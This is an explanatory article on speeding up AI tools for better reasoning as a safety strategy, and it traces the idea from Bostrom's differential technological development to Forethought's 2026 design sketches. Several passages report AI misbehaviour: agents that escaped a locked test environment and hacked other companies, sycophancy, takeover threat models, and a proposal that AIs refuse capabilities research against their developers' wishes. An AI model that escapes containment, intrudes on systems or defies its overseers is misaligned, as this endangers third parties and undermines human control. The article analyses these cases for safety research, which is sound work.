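# Speeding Up AI Tools for Better Reasoning as a Safety Strategy

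## What epistemic AI is and what developing it first would mean

Epistemic AI refers to AI systems and tools designed to help people form accurate beliefs and make well-informed decisions. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and advocates also use the term "AI for epistemics". Examples include programs that forecast elections or check whether a newspaper has reported a study fairly. Some researchers and funders want to speed up the development of these tools so that they come into use before AI that persuades people, manipulates them or takes over their judgment.

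Much of the writing on the proposal comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* divides the field into getting AI systems to give answers that lead people towards the truth and building tools that improve their users' reasoning. Both depend on a system's epistemic capabilities, meaning its abilities to find out, predict, judge and explain what is true. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes these abilities, which are used to understand the world, from those used to build new technology. Forecasting, policy work and philosophy rely on the first kind, and coding, biological research and robotics on the second. Builders usually learn quickly whether a thing works, while people trying to understand events must combine messy evidence from many fields and cope with political bias.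 If that difference is real, developers may be able to advance the first kind of ability somewhat faster than the second.

### Tools for judging what one reads

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) gives an overview of a series on nineteen possible technologies. The sketches are meant to encourage people to build these technologies, most of which nobody has yet built in full.

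Context notes come closest to existing practice. Through the Community Notes feature on the social network X, users can attach a clarifying note to a post, and everyone sees the note if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), a review of such systems, reports that other large platforms have taken up the idea. AI-written notes began to appear on X in 2025, subject to the same human vote. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), in the instalment on collective epistemics, extends the idea to any web page. One AI system would draft a sourced note on a doubtful claim, and another would predict whether readers of different views would find it helpful, so that the note could go up before the claim had spread. Forethought guesses that this would cost 1 to 10 cents for a text the length of a tweet, which is a lot for one reader but very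 little for a post that thousands will see.

Rhetoric highlighting software checks text sentence by sentence. It underlines unsupported claims, emotionally loaded phrases and citations that misrepresent their sources, and shows a one-line explanation when the reader points at one. Writers could also run it on their own drafts. Constant use would be expensive. If someone reads thirty pages an hour and the software makes five language model calls per sentence, as Forethought assumes, an hour's reading would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. The first users are therefore likely to be people for whom a misleading sentence can have serious consequences, such as peer reviewers, legislative staff and fact-checkers.

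A reliability record is roughly a credit history for public speakers. The tool gathers a politician's or pundit's past statements, sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and checks them against primary sources or later events. Users see a score for each type, with a warning for speakers who score badly. However, vague statements are hard to score, and speakers may delete old statements that now look bad or sue over poor ratings.

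Provenance tracing follows a claim back to its sources. A reader who clicks on a statistic sees the chain of citations down to the original data, with an assessment of each link, and can notice when several sources rely on one another. Small errors by the underlying language model can accumulate from link to link, and much of the benefit comes only once the system covers a great deal of text.

The same instalment includes tests of AI systems themselves. One checks for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A tester asks for a judgment where one answer would flatter the user, then changes the details so that the opposite answer would, and checks whether the verdict changes. A truth-tracking tool passes because its outputs depend on the facts, not on what pleases or serves someone.

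Getting these tools to readers may be harder than building them. When Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) presented the sketches from *Some tools for collective epistemics* on a discussion forum, one commenter objected that hardly any browser extensions spread widely. The commenter then found that about 30% of internet users have an ad blocker, and called that hearteningly high. Forethought suggests putting the tools inside platforms that people already use, or giving them to experts whose work others rely on.

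### Tools for looking ahead

The strategic awareness instalment of Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes forecasting on request. A user types an ordinary question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into narrower questions whose answers can be checked later, looks up how often similar things have happened before, searches for recent information, and returns probabilities with an explanation. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters but finds their calibration inconsistent. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) The systems also often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything in their training, which matters because some of the most important questions have few precedents.

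Scenario planning is for users who want to know what might follow from a decision. The system runs hundreds of simulations in plain language, with AI models playing the main actors and another model, the "game master", deciding the effect of each move. It then reports the common outcomes and the points where a small change would have altered them. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and a bias in the game master would distort every run. Even so, an unvalidated tool could have some value, since the point of scenario planning has always been to broaden people's thinking.

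Forethought expects governments and companies to adopt these two tools before the public does. It calls them double-edged because a rich actor could buy better foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Users may also trust them too much. The same forecasting service can support people's judgment if they consult it and then argue with it, but it becomes judgment-replacing AI if they adopt its conclusions without being able or inclined to check them.

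### The two neighbouring groups

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists epistemic tools as one of three groups of applications that could lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The second group helps parties reach and keep agreements, and includes automated negotiators that can work through many possible bargains and AI inspectors that could verify a treaty without leaking what they saw. The third consists of tools that each target a specific risk, such as AI that does research on AI safety, AI that secures computer systems against theft, or screening that stops someone from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus.

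The groups follow the stages of dealing with a threat. People first have to see the problem and think of a response, then agree on it, then carry it out. In practice the groups overlap, since two governments that trust the same forecasts will find it easier to reach a deal. Each group also has its own hazards. Coordination tools, for example, could help a small clique take and keep power, or let one side make threats it cannot later withdraw.

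### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The proposal is based on a wider idea called differential technological development, which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives flame-retardant building materials as a clear example. They make fires less destructive without requiring anyone to give up stoves or electric wiring.

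The same inventions can do more or less harm depending on which comes first. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come earlier, he argues, the Americas would have escaped massive pandemics. The argument draws on Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research stops altogether, people will sooner or later acquire every important capability that technology allows. On that view, a ban mostly delays a technology, but policy can still affect the order in which technologies arrive.

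The protective side takes several forms. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, start from climate policy, where governments have advanced low-emission technologies ahead of others, and ask where else the approach would work. In a forum summary of the preprint they define three kinds of protective technology:

- A safety technology modifies the dangerous one.
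- A defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the dangerous technology as it is.
- A substitute gives similar benefits with less danger.

By these definitions, training a chatbot not to be sycophantic is a safety technology, and a context note under a manipulative post is a defensive technology.

It is often harder to decide which technologies are protective than these definitions suggest. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive because they might help humans keep pace with AI. He has heard others call them "obviously" offensive because a company or government might use them to influence people's minds. He concludes that outsiders with different views should regularly re-examine such labels.

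People can change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up good ones or slowing down bad ones. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons to prefer speeding up. Speeding up a useful tool provokes little opposition, whereas slowing a technology means fighting people who want it. It also takes only one willing group, while a delay fails as soon as another group develops the technology. Sandberg's survey of past bans partly supports this. Bans tended to fail where the technology was cheap, easy to hide and in strong demand, and to work where it needed large, visible facilities or where few people wanted it.

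Training the largest AI models does require large and costly facilities, however, which weakens the case against slowing down. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limiting the most dangerous capabilities, permitting generally useful ones, and encouraging those that help with risks. Close supervision looks feasible because only a handful of companies can afford such training runs. Slowing down can also be protective in itself. The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) can represent this with λ(l, t), the rate at which a harmful technology becomes safe, for example through new laws or safety research, where l is the scale of use and t is time. This rate falls or stays level as l grows, so limiting the scale gives society a better chance of fixing the technology before the harm is large.

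Efforts to speed up epistemic AI can target either an application, which is a particular use of AI such as a forecasting service, or a paradigm, which is a whole way of building AI. For example, developers can assemble an agent from a language model and ordinary software, which lets people follow its intermediate steps, or train the whole agent end to end, which tends to hide them. A paradigm shift might last longer, because later systems build on earlier ones, but Forethought notes that rich companies usually set the dominant paradigm and that competing with them is expensive. Advancing a paradigm may also speed up AI as a whole more than advancing an application would.

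| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| An application or capability | Build a forecasting tool, or collect the data it will need | Reserve for a supervised international project the large training runs that aim at automating AI research |
| A paradigm | Fund early work on agents whose steps people can follow | Tax or regulate the less transparent approach more heavily |

Most proposals for epistemic AI belong in the top left cell.

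### Terms of the dispute

Whether a speed-up is worth funding depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would have released the same tool three months later, a charity that builds it now gains only three months of use. Forethought expects the gain to be a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, and many months or even years for some others.

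Neglectedness, or how little money and labour a problem receives relative to its importance, also bears on this question because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. In 2025 Forethought called this kind of work under-explored and suggested that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on accelerating protective applications. The 30% covers all three groups, not only epistemic tools.

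The value of a three-month gain depends on when it falls. Advocates rely on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing once AI systems do most AI research. They expect the most consequential decisions about AI to come in the critical period around that automation. If capabilities change greatly within months during this period, even a three-month lead could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses.

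Ground truth is an independent check on whether an answer is right. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but philosophical clarifications mostly lack such a check, and readers may prefer an explanation that merely feels satisfying. Without ground truth, developers risk epistemic misalignment, in which a reasoning tool steers its users away from the truth in ways they cannot detect. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people check AI work they could not do or judge unaided, for example by breaking a long argument into small steps and inspecting some of them.

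A weak early tool may also stay in use after better ones appear, because people adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that others already use. Trust lock-in is this kind of lasting reliance on a tool that does not deserve it.

### Four views

The first view is that funders and researchers should speed up epistemic AI now, because even a modest lead could improve the decisions people make in the critical period.

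A second is that the tools will be built anyway, because accurate answers are worth money and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) are already competing to supply them. A separate effort would mostly duplicate their work.

Others think building the tools is itself dangerous. Improving their reasoning may also improve the capabilities people fear, and anyone who wants to mislead people could use a trusted adviser very effectively.

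On the fourth view, the tools may help, but other work should come first, such as research on controlling AI systems or rules for the companies that build them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a related doubt about defensive technologies in general. It is pessimistic about relying on them under light regulation, because the defences would have to work well enough in every relevant domain, but it accepts that the approach might avert some risks.

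## How the proposal took shape, 2002 to 2026

The proposal to speed up epistemic AI combines two older concerns. The first was the order in which technologies arrive, which writers raised about nanotechnology and biological weapons as much as about AI. The second was that machines might become very good at persuading people. Work on truthful AI brought the two together around 2021, and from 2024 a few researchers turned the combination into an explicit programme.

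### From technologies to institutions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a few violators do limited damage, but it is useless against a self-replicating machine that could wreck the natural environment after a single release. Bostrom therefore preferred to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that vaccines, sensors and protective gear would come before biological weapons spread, and defences against hostile nanomachines before many countries could build them.

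The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg points to the Mohists, followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi during the Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also taught threatened cities how to defend themselves, so that aggression would not be worthwhile.

Bostrom gave special weight to technologies that would lower many risks at once. He named intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, because they could "make us smarter individually and collectively" and make regulations easier to enforce. This was already the outline of a case for epistemic tools. But he put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in the same group. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could advise on policy and shorten the time between the first dangerous nanomachines and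 adequate defences. Today's advocates of epistemic AI keep his principle but more or less reverse how he applied it to superintelligence. They want good advice from weaker systems, early enough to help people decide what to do about stronger ones.

Around 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea to "differential intellectual progress", which puts progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. For AI, this meant that work on the scientific and philosophical problems of safety should outpace work on capability. Under the broader term, philosophy and better forecasting methods could also count as worth speeding up.

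Brian Tomasik's essay *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, applied the idea to society as a whole. Tomasik imagined people in the Middle Ages advancing so fast that they were on the verge of general AI. He thought their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but not enough to match the centuries of extra wisdom the real world gained by advancing more slowly. He wanted wisdom to grow faster relative to technology, through liberal-arts education, more cosmopolitan thinking and institutions for cooperation.

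The suggestions in the essay that most resemble today's proposals came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI. He listed forecasting tournaments like those of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services; prediction markets, where people bet on future events; and "science courts" to settle disputed technical questions. In support, he recalled a view he attributed to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, was valuable mostly because major institutions would be foolish or ignorant about AI. On that view, making those institutions wiser or better informed would be another way to address the same problem.

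Tomasik was unsure about this and put two question marks after the heading. He wrote that better forecasting would indirectly speed up technology in general, and that armed forces might use it to accelerate arms races. He also guessed that direct work on AI was worth more per dollar, though not vastly more. By 2013 he had raised two of today's main objections, that the tools contribute to dangerous progress and that the money would do more elsewhere.

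Until 2022 the idea circulated mainly among people worried about existential risk. That year Sandbrink and colleagues presented it to the wider research and policy community in what they believed was the first academic article to set it out comprehensively. Their forum post on the preprint mentions that they considered and dropped the name "responsible innovation sequencing". They also saw merit in defining technology broadly enough to include methods, techniques and principles for designing institutions, a definition that would cover forecasting tournaments.

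The original version of the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues called differential technology development a "responsible innovation principle". By the December 2023 revision, the title called it an "innovation governance consideration", and the abstract described it as a way to generate options for policymakers to weigh alongside other factors. The weaker wording suits the paper's findings. The approach depends on predicting what a technology will do and influencing when it arrives, and the paper finds that each is only sometimes possible. This also suggests a further use for epistemic tools, since better forecasting would make it easier to apply the approach to other technologies.

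### The worry about persuasion

The second concern became prominent after language models began to write fluent text. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) described six kinds of tool that might improve. Some already existed, such as the software campaigns use to analyse their audiences and the feeds that choose what people read. Others were chatbots, "coaches" that advise users on how to win over the person they are talking to, drugs that make people suggestible, and crafted inputs that make an AI system change sides.

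Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and improving defences, so he predicted a moderate decline in public reasoning. He thought even this could be serious, because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving problems with AI. He saw a 5% chance that persuasion was a more important problem than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and doubted that anyone could do much to prevent it.

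Kokotajlo also considered whether the side that is right might win more often if every side of a debate has powerful software for making arguments. He called this possible but not probable, because two decades of widespread internet use had not worked out that way. The evidence is thin, since the same decades produced Wikipedia and good search engines, as he acknowledged. But much of the later case for truth-tracking tools depends on the same doubt, because accurate tools would not need a head start if open competition between persuaders favoured the truth.

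Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, defined the threat more exactly. Barnes also estimated the probability that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce each system at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, but called these figures "very made-up".

| System | What it would do to about half of the people who use it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly persuasive avatar | People who know that it may be lying still trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
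| Companion | After some months, people have an emotional bond with it, and it sways their opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | People ask it for advice on questions they cannot check, and let it filter the information they receive | 30% |

AI assistants are a difficult case for epistemic AI. People come to trust an assistant because it is right about everyday matters where they know the answer, and then they trust it on matters where they don't. An honest forecasting service would gain its users' trust in much the same way.

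Barnes thought persuasion might come early, partly because conversations are short and their results are quick to measure, which suits machine learning. At $20 an hour, $100 million pays for about 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people report their opinions afterwards. Training a model to explain things correctly is harder, because someone has to know whether the explanation is right. A company that trains only on customer feedback may therefore build a persuasive system unintentionally, because customers reward a system for telling them what they already believe.

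Evidence on human persuasion, however, suggested that people are hard to persuade. Canvassing and political advertising seemed to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Evolution should also have made people hard to manipulate in brief encounters with strangers. Barnes answered that human persuaders have little time, while an AI companion can talk to each person for months. This is a fair reply, because studies of leaflets or television advertisements reveal little about an assistant that someone consults every day. But it also means that the strongest version of the worry about AI persuasion had almost no direct evidence behind it in 2021.

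Barnes thought the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of standard alignment failure scenarios, but large enough to work on. Barnes's suggestions included systems that can tell manipulative content from useful content, so that people could filter what they read, and a norm that developers should train models for truthfulness and calibration instead of particular values. Barnes also urged support for Ought, a small laboratory already building reasoning tools.

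### Truthful AI and the first tools

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) worked out what a norm of truthfulness would require. They feared that a single system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people without anyone intending it. For example, a sales system that picks whichever statement is most likely to close the deal will pick false ones whenever those sell better.

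Their main distinction was between honesty and truthfulness. An honest system makes only statements that it believes, and a truthful one makes only statements that are true. They chose truthfulness as the standard because outsiders can check whether a statement is true without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. An honesty rule also has a loophole, since training that rewards a falsehood may produce a system that sincerely believes it and so passes every test of honesty.

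No system can be right all the time, so Evans and colleagues proposed that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard could rise as systems improve. Certification bodies would assess systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements. They thought society could hold machines to stricter standards than people, because it can monitor machines more closely and fewer people would defend a machine's right to lie.

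They also warned that political interests might capture whatever body decides what is true and use it for censorship or propaganda, or that the rules might lock in the opinions of the day. To reduce these risks, they proposed forbidding only egregious untruths and letting AI systems propose unconventional views. That limit is sensible, but it leaves the standard weakest on the questions where people disagree most and want help most.

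In 2021 AI produced little of what people read. Evans and colleagues expected that early standards might persist for decades, as a constitution does, so work done before AI became important could have an outsized effect. This argument about timing influenced later advocates of epistemic AI, who now apply it to tools and the reputations those tools acquire.

Ought had started with the practical side of the problem. When it was new, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a $525,000 grant for it. Together with a second grant, this would let Ought hire up to three people. Ought expected machine learning to transform every field with plentiful data and easily measurable objectives, and asked whether it would also make people wiser. The worry was that a computer can learn to win at chess from the results of games, but nobody has a comparable score for good judgment.

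Ought first ran experiments on breaking an evaluation into small parts. After these ended in 2019, it built Elicit, originally a tool for forecasters. Ought said it helped them express a prediction as a range of probabilities, track how their beliefs changed, and get an alert when a forecast moved. By 2022, Elicit had become a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature.

Ought's design principle, which mattered more than the particular product, was to supervise the process of reasoning instead of its outcome. A system trained on outcomes learns to produce answers that evaluators like, which is risky when they cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one. Training on process instead teaches the system to follow steps that people can inspect. Ought argued that this would support open-ended reasoning in the short run and alignment in the long run. Elicit, the company that grew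 out of the product, still describes its mission as scaling up good reasoning, which it defines as reasoning that reliably leads to true beliefs and good decisions.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, arrived at a similar list of technologies from a different starting point. His essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) responded to people who wanted to accelerate all technology. Buterin shared their enthusiasm but argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

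Buterin sorted defensive technologies into those that protect people from physical attack, disease, hacking and bad information. He separated the last two by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree when a thief empties someone's account, but often not when two camps accuse each other of spreading lies. In those disputes, a defence that depends on an official judge of the truth becomes a weapon for whoever appoints the judge. Buterin therefore liked Community Notes, which have no such judge, and prediction markets, which reward whoever turns out to be right.

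Buterin's main argument for defence is political, whereas longtermists give most weight to humanity's long-run future. He argues that small communities can live in peace without a strong ruler where defending is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but that easy attack leads to either chaos or a central power that both protects and controls people. He told effective altruists, whose movement includes many longtermists, that d/acc was essentially their own idea of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

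Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies to pursue because it makes regulation enforceable, and he was willing to consider a pre-emptive strike on a country that refused to regulate a sufficiently dangerous invention. Buterin wants defensive technology partly so that nobody needs such powers. The two views could also lead to different judgments of an excellent forecasting system that only one government can use. A longtermist may count it as progress if it makes that government less likely to blunder into a catastrophe. By Buterin's standard it could leave the world worse off, because it widens the gap between that government and everyone else.

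In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin restated the aim as shifting the balance towards defence without giving central authorities more power. He also addressed the objection that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready. For that case he suggested legal liability for AI and, as a last resort, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. This is a large concession from someone wary of central control, and it shows how much d/acc depends on having time.

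### An explicit programme

By the end of 2023 most parts of the proposal existed, but nobody had combined them into a plan of work for AI and reasoning. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, did this in January 2024 with Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). He listed three areas of work: advancing AI that answers important questions, getting people to trust such AI as much as it deserves, and passing laws against harmful persuasion. One of his favourite projects was an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions and publish its full reasoning, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for donations.

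Finnveden's August 2024 analysis, which Forethought published as a personal view, was more selective. Finnveden proposed judging technical projects by whether their benefits would last as general models improved and whether they would show AI companies and governments what such tools can do. This caution was partly because large increases in computing power have tended to overtake clever specialised methods.

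Several of these texts draw on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Barnes based *Risks from AI persuasion* heavily on Shulman's ideas, and Finnveden credited him for many of the ideas in both of his pieces. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another co-author of *Truthful AI*, later helped present Forethought's design sketches. When the same argument appears in 2013, 2021 and 2024, it is often one line of thought developing rather than independent groups reaching the same conclusion. Buterin's essay is the clearest partial exception, though he acknowledged that it drew on differential technology development.

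Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* followed in March 2025. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the case for haste in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expected very rapid development even if growth in computing power stopped and AI systems did not improve themselves. If they are right, institutions would have to make decisions in a few years that previous generations spread over a lifetime.

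In September 2025, 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good through their careers, published a profile on using AI to improve society's decisions. Forethought's 2026 design sketches then described specific AI tools for this purpose, rather than the reasons for building them.

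## The case for speeding up epistemic AI

Advocates of epistemic AI seldom set out their case as a formal argument, but most of their writing relies on four claims:

1. Much of the risk of catastrophe comes from errors that well-informed people would not make.
2. AI will change how people form beliefs, and the direction this takes early on will tend to reinforce itself.
3. Useful tools are within reach.
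4. Deliberate effort can bring those tools forward.

If all four hold, a modest amount of work now could improve the most important decisions people make about AI. The case depends on some of them more than others. If early gains faded after a few years, the case would weaken but not fail, because a temporary gain could cover the critical period. But if catastrophes came mainly from something other than error, better tools would do little to prevent them. Whether more work can speed up the tools depends largely on what independent projects can add to frontier developers' products.

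### Errors that informed people would avoid

In a 2024 analysis published by Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want a takeover, but he thinks many of them underestimate the danger. His estimate of the probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He argues similarly that hardly anyone wants human extinction, and he strongly suspects that everyone else could stop the few who do.

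Nobody can check this estimate against past takeovers, because there haven't been any. It reflects the view of one informed person, Finnveden, who is arguing for the work it supports. It is also a ratio, so it fits a fall from 40% to under 20% as well as one from 4% to under 2%. It does show where Finnveden thinks the danger lies. Someone who expected takeover because controlling advanced AI is technically almost impossible, and who thought people would build it whatever they believed, would estimate a much smaller reduction.

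The estimate is also for a world in which people already have accurate beliefs, which no tool will bring about by itself. Suppose the risk is 20%, accurate beliefs would halve it, and a project raises the chance of reaching that world by two percentage points. The project then lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points (2% of 10 points). That is far less than halving it, but it could still be an excellent return on a small budget.

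Errors may also do more harm during an intelligence explosion, which Forethought expects to bring decisions that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral status of digital beings. Governments usually have years to notice and repeal a bad policy. They would have less time if equally big decisions came a few months apart.

Events in 2026 offer some evidence that leaders' beliefs affect their actions. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this rattled Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading proponent of acceleration. OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman said the industry might have to pace development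 so society could adapt.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a similar change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. He now thinks it makes sense because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because the OpenAI incident made him fear that more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

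Both men changed their position after learning something, as the argument from error would predict. But they learned it from a security breach, after about a decade of warnings about AI safety. Altman called it the first breach he had experienced "viscerally". An accurate forecast of the breach six months earlier might have had no more effect on them than the other warnings did.

### Whether good or bad reasoning reinforces itself

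Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) sorts AI's possible effects on public reasoning into improvements, unintended damage and deliberate abuse. The improvements would come because AI can think more cheaply than people and spread knowledge that now tends to stay within specialist communities. Besides the tools for forecasting and checking claims, Forethought imagines detailed briefings before high-stakes decisions and coaches that warn users when they are about to do something they may regret.

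AI could also cause unintended harm. Technology may change so quickly that even the best tools cannot help people follow events. Attention-grabbing ideas may spread faster than true ones, and plausible errors may pile up in fields where claims are hard to check. Some people may end up in bubbles where an AI system filters everything they hear.

Abuse could include tailored propaganda, floods of readable reports that bury inconvenient facts, and surveillance so close that people are afraid to say what they think. Abuse could also be unintentional. For example, a company might use its own profits as a training signal for an assistant without realising that this would bias the assistant's advice.

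Forethought thinks that public reasoning could become much better or much worse, and that the early direction matters because each state tends to sustain itself. Reasoning well helps people recognise good tools and information, which improve their reasoning further, so people who reason badly find it harder to see what would help. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of good reasoning sustaining itself, and cults as examples of bad reasoning doing so. Many cults isolate their members from friends who ask questions, and Scientology treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

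AI adds feedback loops of its own. Models learn from text that earlier models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early systems also shape what users expect, and so what companies can sell. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a report on market sentiment. Other AI systems read and spread the report, which may help create the sentiment it describes.

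Finnveden adds a reason to start early. People may support a new method more readily while they still expect it to confirm their beliefs. Once they learn that it contradicts them, they may oppose it.

Forethought concedes that several forces have limited such swings in the past, but expects AI to weaken them.

| What has limited past swings | Why AI may weaken the limit |
|---|---|
| Pushing public reasoning in either direction takes human effort, and people may refuse to help with deception | Automated labour makes it cheap to keep pushing |
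| People adapt: liars become subtler when checking improves, and the public finds new ways to check when trust collapses | People adapt at human speed, while AI changes conditions faster |
| People are not infinitely suggestible, and facts or other communities contradict false beliefs | AI may make it harder to reach ground truth or hear from other communities |
| Some events are too complex or uncertain to predict, which caps improvement | AI can handle more complexity, and present reasoning is probably well below the cap |

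Forethought also suggests that runaway change may be more likely to make things worse than better. Companies and governments may be too slow to stop their staff from drifting into AI bubbles. Good tools may bring steadier improvement. For example, provenance is hard to fake, so tracing claims to their sources would help even if politicians switched to subtler rhetoric. If this is right, the case for preventing a decline is stronger than the case for expecting lasting progress.

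A feedback loop can exist and still be weak. Suppose good tools give public reasoning an advantage today, and each new generation of AI systems multiplies that advantage by a factor g. After n generations, the advantage is gⁿ times its original size. Over ten generations, it shrinks to about a tenth of its original size if g is 0.8 and grows to about 2.6 times that size if g is 1.1. The effects of early direction therefore compound only if g stays above 1 for a while.

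The available evidence mostly concerns diversity of ideas. The researcher Peterson uses the term *knowledge collapse* for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Doom Researching* (2026), a review, describes a test of this idea on real usage data. The test found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT models, but diversity rose in some periods, and the researchers claimed only partial support for the idea. The review also cites a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 61 results from 19 studies, which found that AI use made people's ideas slightly more alike. The effect was stronger in narrowly defined tasks than in open-ended ones.

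These findings suggest that AI can influence what people write and think, but they don't show that it makes beliefs less accurate. As *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out, outputs may become more uniform because models have become more accurate. Uniformity isn't a problem in itself, but it becomes one when people stop encountering views outside the narrow set that AI systems promote. A good fact-checking service would also make people's beliefs more alike, at least about settled facts.

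*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of the loop between models and human behaviour "genuinely unknown". It also questions whether researchers can still find people whose behaviour AI has not shaped. Without such people, those effects will be harder to measure.

The historical cases are also weak support, because Forethought picked them knowing how they turned out. Cults sustain false beliefs among their members while the surrounding society goes on largely as before. Finnveden is less confident that early choices have lasting effects than that AI's influence on reasoning is important. He can easily imagine AI companies either investing steadily in forecasting and strategic analysis or neglecting them in favor of technical research, but he says this may only reflect his ignorance.

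### AI advisers as an off-ramp

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, applies the argument from error to the decision whether to let an uncontrolled intelligence explosion begin. He starts with three conditions: people turn to AI advisers they trust, the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods, and different advisers share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. If all three hold and the explosion really is dangerous, the advisers would tell their users to avoid it, and humanity could coordinate around that advice to leave the race before its most dangerous stretch.

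Goldhaber opposes building advisers to argue for a pause, because people would stop trusting advisers whose conclusions were set in advance. He also accepts that wise advisers might not recommend stopping.

In one of his two scenarios, members of the public all have good advisers and learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion. They also know that everyone else has received similar advice, which matters because people who privately favour a halt may keep quiet until they are sure others agree. In the other scenario, governments consult advisers about a contest in which each might sabotage its rivals' AI projects. The advisers explain what each move would lead to and help design hardware and institutions that let governments verify an agreement.

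Wei Dai (2026) suggests in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* that AI systems that are good at strategy might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is too dangerous because they cannot yet solve alignment. They could then help people bring about a pause. Dai had earlier hoped to make AI better at philosophy but now thinks strategy may be easier to teach, because the aim is clearer and it builds on lower-level planning that developers already know how to train. The approach works only if the systems are aligned, since misaligned systems could use the same skill to take over.

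David Mannheim considers a more direct version in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*. He points out that companies could punish a system for refusing or keep retraining it until it stopped. AI systems might also fail to coordinate with one another, as people do. Dai prefers systems that persuade and assist people, which leaves the decision with humans and does not depend on the systems defying their developers.

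At least one frontier developer takes the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) suggests that future models might be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they could not solve alignment. It also describes an alternative in which small faults in today's models compound as models build their successors, until people lose control.

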